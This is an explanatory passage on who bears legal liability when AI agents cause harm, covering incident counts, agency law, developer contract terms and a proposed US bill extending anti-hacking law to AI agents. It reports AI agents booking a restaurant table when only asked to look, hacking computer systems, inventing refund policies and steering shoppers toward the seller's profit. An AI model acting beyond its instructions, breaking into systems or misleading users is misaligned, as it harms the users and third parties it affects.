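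The security firm Manifold has counted 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025, and half of them took 70 days or more to come to light, according to *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026). Security controls detected only 11 of the 59. Manifold sells security, and its count includes only incidents that somebody eventually disclosed, so it can't show how common such incidents are. It does suggest that organisations running agents often don't find the problems themselves.

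Most incidents are much smaller. Vogel describes an investor who asked his AI assistant to look for available tables at restaurants. It booked one, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee.

Two lawsuits are testing who must answer for OpenAI's agents. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. It says OpenAI can't escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the California case, OpenAI has pointed out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps reflect well on the company, but they don't cover the cost of repairing any damage.

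### The old rule about agents

For centuries, lawyers have handled this kind of problem with the rule that whoever acts through another acts personally. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* quotes the rule in Latin, *qui facit per alium facit per se*. The person who gives the job is called the principal. If a shop assistant promises a customer a refund, the shop usually has to pay it even if the assistant got the policy wrong, because the shop gave the assistant the job of serving customers.

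Software fits this rule only loosely. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it rather than as an agent, Dickinson Wright explains. This makes the company's position worse, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for his own purposes, and a company can't argue that about a tool. Nearly every American state has also adopted a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a company even if no person looked at it. California now bars companies from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

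A company whose agent gives a wrong answer or places a wrong order will probably have to honour it or pay compensation. It is harder to hold a company liable when its agent hacks a computer system, because the main US federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have acted intentionally. An agent has no intention in the legal sense, and its operator may not have known what it was doing. A victim can still sue for carelessness, but would have to show which precautions the company should have taken, and the company holds most of the evidence for that.

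Under the old rule, a human agent also owes loyalty to the principal. A shopping assistant built by a large online shop might instead steer customers to whatever earns the shop most. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026, would give such assistants a legal duty to act in the user's interest. Goodman (2026) notes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that much of what the duty requires, such as a way for users to see what their agent has done, is not yet in place.

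### "Solely responsible"

Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Such a clause binds only the developer and its customer. If Air Canada had bought its chatbot on these terms, it would still have owed Moffatt the money and would have had no claim against the seller. A third party whose server is damaged by an agent has not agreed to the clause and can still try to sue the developer. The clause mostly affects businesses that use the product, and small firms lack the bargaining power to change it.

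The developer has a fair point about some mistakes, because it doesn't know whether a customer has given an agent access to one mailbox or to the company's bank account, and it can't check every instruction. But the customer can't inspect or retrain the model. If the model tends to invent refund policies, only the developer can fix it for everyone. The same argument supports making vendors answer for hiring software. It would make more sense for the customer to answer for bad instructions and excessive permissions, and the developer for faults in the model. Telling the two apart will require good records, and Vogel found in a simulated crisis with senior executives that the records lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what the agent had done.

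### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to

- an operator that knowingly runs an AI agent which recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking;
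- a developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Developers could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and Murphy said the heads of big AI companies could go to prison. The US and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop an operator or developer from committing such offences.

The words "had reason to know" matter because, if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by not testing what its agents can do. The largest developers already test their models for hacking skills, so they would find it hard to plead ignorance.

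Hawley argues for the bill by comparing AI to any other product. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said at a Senate hearing the day before that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds like the strict liability that Nissenbaum proposed, but under the bill a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable even if its agent did great damage. Courts would have to decide what is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. It is also odd to ask whether an agent behaved "recklessly", because recklessness normally describes a state of mind.

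The milder standard is probably right for a law that can send people to prison. A stricter one would be better for compensation, because the owner of a damaged system did nothing wrong and the developer is usually better able to insure against the loss. The cost might fall hardest on small developers and people who release models for free.

The bill may not pass. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, arguing that it could hold back American technology. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help a passenger who got a wrong answer from a chatbot or a hospital that lost the contract for its ceiling lifts.
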